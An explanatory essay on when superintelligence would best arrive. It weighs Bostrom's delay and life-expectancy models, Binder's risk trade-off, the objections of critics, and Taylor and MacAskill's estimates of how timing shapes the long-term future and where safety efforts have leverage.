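Without discounting, delay can look like either a very large loss or almost none. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the part of the universe we can reach, so every year of delay loses a huge amount of potential good. But he concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, should put safety ahead of speed to maximise the chance that people eventually settle the universe.

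Suppose a good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. A 50-year delay would lose one twenty-millionth of its value. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of its value, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years. Under these assumptions, a superintelligence in 2080 has almost the same expected impact as one in 2030, if it is equally likely to arrive and to go well.

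Some resources do slip out of reach in the meantime. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and according to *A Map of the Universe*, we can never reach galaxies that now have a redshift above 1.69. (Redshift measures how far expansion has stretched their light.) Toby Ord studied such limits in *The edges of our universe* (2021), and a rough calculation shows how slowly they close in. The boundary is about 16 billion light years away. On a map that expands with the universe, it moves inwards by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by

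3 ÷ 16 billion ≈ 1 part in 5 billion

A 50-year delay therefore reduces the number of reachable galaxies by about one part in 100 million. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would make up for this loss.

The greater danger of waiting is that humanity could destroy itself some other way in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this accumulating risk against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, superintelligence would end them, and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 per cent of its current level each year. Waiting then lowers the total risk until the risk from AI falls to about 1 per cent. Below that level, a year of safety work removes less than the 0.1 percentage points of risk that a year of waiting adds. Binder was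 surprised at how easily it could turn out to be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

In this example, waiting 50 years loses about 5 per cent of the future's value, roughly five million times the value of the lost galaxies. The 5 per cent loss depends entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would end the other dangers. If it would leave them as they are, they give no reason to hurry.

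*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this kind of reasoning because only short-term consequences are at all predictable. It argues that people should therefore be very reluctant to accept large, concrete harms to those now alive in return for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. This is a fair objection to most claims about the distant future, but it is weaker against claims about extinction, because we can be sure that nobody will be alive in a million years if everyone dies this century.

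### The cost of delay if only people alive today count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers what would be best for people who already exist and leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

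(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's next model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and meanwhile people keep dying at the normal rate. His solution implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

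(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives 19 per cent. At that level of risk, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. It would also add a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. Multiplying this by the 81 per cent chance that the launch would have gone well gives a loss of about two points.

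The table shows the best delay at this rate of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life afterwards twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

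Discounting future benefits can make the best launch date later or earlier. If superintelligence only makes life longer, the main benefit is centuries away, so impatient people have less reason to hurry. But if it also makes life twice as good, they want the better life soon. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and life afterwards is twice as good, the best delay is about 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

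The best delay is much longer when safety work is slow and people discount the future. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best choice is to wait 29 years, or 93 years if the risk starts at 95 per cent. So a distant superintelligence is sometimes the better choice even in a model that counts only living people.

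More often, waiting leaves people alive today worse off. Bostrom considers a case in which human-level AI is 20 years away by default, launching it now would carry a 50 per cent risk, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year until then. He finds that if people could choose the date, they should launch about 16 years earlier than the default. This result assumes that safety work would speed up once researchers had the real system to study, so reaching that stage sooner would make the launch safer.

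Counting only the benefits to people alive today has much the same effect as discounting. At an annual death rate of 1/40, 29 per cent of them would still be alive in 50 years, and 8 per cent in a century. This is equivalent to discounting the value of a distant superintelligence at 2.5 per cent a year, before any pure time preference. Adding a 3 per cent discount rate for time preference leaves 6 per cent of the value after 50 years.

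This also explains most of the conflict between Bostrom's two papers. In the extinction example above, each year of waiting put 0.1 per cent of the future at risk, so it was worth waiting until AI risk fell to about 1 per cent. For people alive today, the yearly loss is 2.5 per cent, so with equally fast safety work they should launch when AI risk falls to 19 per cent.

The best date also depends on how long a person has left to live. Under the same formula, if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of 54 per cent, and someone with sixty years left only 13 per cent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

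Medical progress could change these results. If researchers found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom thinks this is more plausible if human-level AI is still decades away. Such progress would also leave less for the eventual superintelligence to do. For example, if doctors had already cured most of ageing by 2070, a superintelligence that cured the rest in 2080 would make a smaller difference.

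### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the position he takes Bostrom to be defending as "abhorrent". He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and treats people as if they wanted little except a long and pleasant life. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

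Häggström points out that in some cases launching at once is the best choice in the models even with a 95 per cent chance of disaster. This holds only if waiting would do nothing to reduce the risk. If safety work cut the risk by even 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay would be about 17 years.

Häggström has also objected to calculations about future people. In a 2016 book, he discussed Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take it literally. In both cases, he worries that someone will act on a formula that leaves out most of what people value.

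Discussing the surgery comparison on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that a real patient's wishes decide whether the operation goes ahead, and that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, and that AI could help explain the world to them.

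Habryka's objection is harder to answer. He argued that if every earlier generation had reasoned like this, each would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom said he would not defend the approach as correct all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more complex view. He also writes in his paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

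Bostrom's results depend heavily on leaving out future people. He says in a note that the risk in his models could stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The models therefore treat a 19 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 19 per cent of people, or more than 1.5 billion. Most people would find it monstrous to kill that many to extend everyone else's lives. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble even worse, because the killing would leave survivors who could have descendants.

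Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. If the bad outcome were as terrible as 1,400 years of good life are good, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

### Whether a later arrival leads to a better future

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the impact is equally large at every date. But the impact can be good or bad, and the date may affect which it is. In their Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill estimate how good the long-term future would be if full automation of AI research came by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over.

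They simplify by treating the value of the future as the chance that it will be close to the best possible. They calculate this chance by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. Each cell lists Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

| Taylor / MacAskill | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny group doesn't seize nearly all the world's resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
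| No other global catastrophe occurs | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can reach agreements | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The second row mainly covers war and engineered pandemics. Its values fall slightly at later dates because people would have more years in which they could start a war or build a biological weapon before superintelligence can help prevent either.

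"Good enough" values are ones that would lead people to the right conclusions if they reflected properly. MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's because he thinks the standard may be very high, perhaps so high that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet it. The fourth step can fail if people lock in their values too early, suppress important ideas or can't reach agreements with groups that want something different.

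Both estimates are highest for 2035. In 2027, a sudden takeoff makes it more likely that a few people will seize power or lock in hastily chosen values. By 2045, authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to control much of the future.

These differences between dates are small compared with the disagreement between the two authors. Taylor's estimate for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's, while each author's highest estimate is less than twice their lowest. MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal. Taylor's column lists 0.14 for 2045, but her four factors multiply to 0.16.

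Taylor calls her figures for the last three steps "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the fourth step. Both first expected later dates to be better because short timelines seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds when they considered China's likely influence.

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates also leave out the risk of AI takeover, which they think is probably lower on longer timelines. If that risk were 30 per cent in 2027 and 15 per cent in 2045 (invented figures), MacAskill's overall value would be about 0.031 for 2027 and 0.037 for 2045, so the later date would be better. Taylor's would still be higher for 2027.

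Neither Taylor nor MacAskill discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, delaying superintelligence by eight years would make the future that depends on it count for 21 per cent less. That would eliminate Taylor's preference for 2035 over 2027 and greatly reduce MacAskill's.

### What people can do about it now

In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

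Ng means that the problem is too far off for anyone to do useful work on it today. His remark doesn't imply that the impact would be small, since an overcrowded Mars could be dreadful for the people living on it. Russell answers that people are already working hard to bring the new situation about, so they should prepare for it as they go. He also asks whether we would ignore an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. That asteroid would do as much damage as the same one arriving next year, and we should start work on deflecting it once the time left is not much longer than the work would take.

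Forethought uses "leverage" for the difference that a person's efforts would make if AI research became fully automated at a given date. It leaves out how likely that date is. For people trying to prevent an AI takeover,

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it in the 2027 world by 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 points on MacAskill's. Focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only if people could reduce the risk proportionally more there, or if they think 2027 is sufficiently more likely.

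For people trying to improve the future in some other way, such as by preventing coups, the formula is

leverage = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether such improvements get easier or harder with time. Since they think takeover is less likely on longer timelines, they tentatively recommend that these people focus on dates such as 2045.

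Even if superintelligence would have a large impact, people today can have little influence over it if it arrives late. Suppose the effect of a safety rule passed in 2026 halves every ten years, as officials leave and the technology changes. By 2080, only about 2 per cent of its effect would remain, however powerful the superintelligence turned out to be. Forethought gives a similar reason to expect less influence over a later arrival. Many safety researchers now work in or with the leading AI companies, but by 2045 the leading project might belong to a government or be in China. More governments and charities would probably be working on the problem by then, so each person's contribution would matter less.

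A long delay gives funding and training more time to have an effect. Taylor and MacAskill expect experienced researchers who can start immediately to have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within a few years, because few others could help in time. They think funders have more leverage if this happens closer to 2035, since new organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well.

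Some preparation for a distant date also has to start early. Taylor and MacAskill's examples include reaching out to school and university students and supporting junior politicians. Neither would achieve much by 2027, but by 2045 some of those people could be running laboratories or governments.
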